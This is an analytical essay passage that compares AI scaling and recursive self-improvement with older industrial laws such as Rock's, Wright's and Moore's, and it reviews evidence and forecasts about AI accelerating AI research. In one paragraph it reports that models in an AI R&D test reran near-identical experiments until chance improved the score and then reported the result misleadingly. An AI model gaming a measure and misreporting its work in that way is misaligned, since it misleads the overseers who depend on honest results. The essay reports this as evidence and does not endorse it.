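In a power law, each equal proportional reduction in loss above the floor multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving that loss takes about 49 times as much compute, and halving it again takes about 2,400 times the original amount.

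Chipmakers also had rising costs. Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and by 2015 a factory cost about $14 billion. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so if a factory made the same number of chips, its cost per transistor would have halved every four years. The industry could therefore keep paying for larger factories. Factory costs may have levelled off in the late 1990s, however, which would mean Rock's law stopped holding.

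Rock's law predicts that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. To keep compute on trend, AI spending would have to grow 3.6-fold a year, or 168-fold over the same period. If investors stopped paying for that growth, the relation between compute and loss could still hold, but every forecast that gives a date would be too early.

A shortage of new text could also slow progress, since repeating old text has diminishing value. Developers have partly avoided this by improving their data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a comparison of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the pretraining progress than better designs did, mostly through improved filtering and artificially generated text. This makes a hard data limit less likely, but it also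 means that tokens from 2019 and 2026 are not equivalent, so a formula fitted to the old data would have underestimated later models.

### When AI does AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build their successors. Whether this leads to a lasting acceleration depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements become harder to find, as they did for chips. Suppose the first doubling in the efficiency of AI methods takes a year, and each later doubling goes f times as fast as the one before. The total time for m doublings, in years, is

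1 + 1/f + 1/f² + … + 1/f^(m−1)

Ten doublings take about four and a half years if f is 1.25, and 33 years if f is 0.8. These values of f are invented, but forecasters mainly disagree about whether f is above 1 and how long it could stay there.

Google DeepMind's statements differ on how much AI is speeding up its own development. The laboratory's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D"; AI automated parts of the work, but people were still involved. At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models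 in about five weeks, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement process runs on its own.

Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps the pace steady, and frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster gains in ability. The October report is better evidence of the pace of progress because DeepMind based it on an assessment of its research process, while the reports of the interview include no measured speed-up.

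The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's capability index, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence that f can stay above 1, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

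AI performed less impressively in a direct test of its research ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The better model achieved at most 15% of that paper's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then reported it misleadingly. The test covered only one technique, and newer models have since come out. Some of them still did not fully match the paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

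### Patel, Erdil and the sceptics

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Part of the evidence is how much AI the laboratories use. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is rapid growth in an input to research, and it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

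Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, even if nobody understands why they work.

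Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the difficult part is choosing a measure that a model cannot game. Patel replies that such measures include loss on held-out text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu has the stronger case on present evidence. Loss on web text was only weakly related to reasoning scores across models from different developers, and the models that Owen and Bye tested did game their measure. But developers do not need a perfect measure, because they have made large gains with imperfect ones and people can still check the most promising results.

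Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts how far the feedback loop would go. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI would keep accelerating research through many orders of magnitude of improvement with roughly fixed computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such sustained acceleration above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

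Erdil's caution is reasonable, because one doubling of the pace at one company is little evidence about whether it will keep doubling. But ruling out acceleration is also hard to defend, and even Erdil's lower figure is too large to leave out of a safety plan.

### Which older law each trend resembles

| AI trend | Closest older law | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute | Wright's law | Experiments can separate causes, but each fit covers one training method |
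| Task success against loss | Clock speed against transistor count | The link can fail on one task and hold on another, and no known physical constant sets its limit |
| Time horizon against date | Moore's law | Anyone can count transistors, but a horizon depends on the tasks and on the people timed |
| Spending on training | Rock's law | AI spending has to grow far faster to sustain the trend |

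The relation between compute and loss deserves more trust than Wright's law if the training method stays the same and the extrapolation is no longer than those already tested. Trends in time horizons deserve less trust than Moore's law did in its best decades, because chipmakers turned Moore's law into a timetable that their suppliers could plan around, and nobody coordinates a comparable schedule for AI abilities.

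The older laws offer no close precedent for AI that does AI research. Solar modules don't help design better solar modules. Computers helped engineers design new chips, but each doubling in density still took more researchers. If AI can do those researchers' work, the main reason to expect steady progress no longer applies. The record of older laws is therefore more useful for judging how AI progress might slow than for estimating how much it could accelerate.
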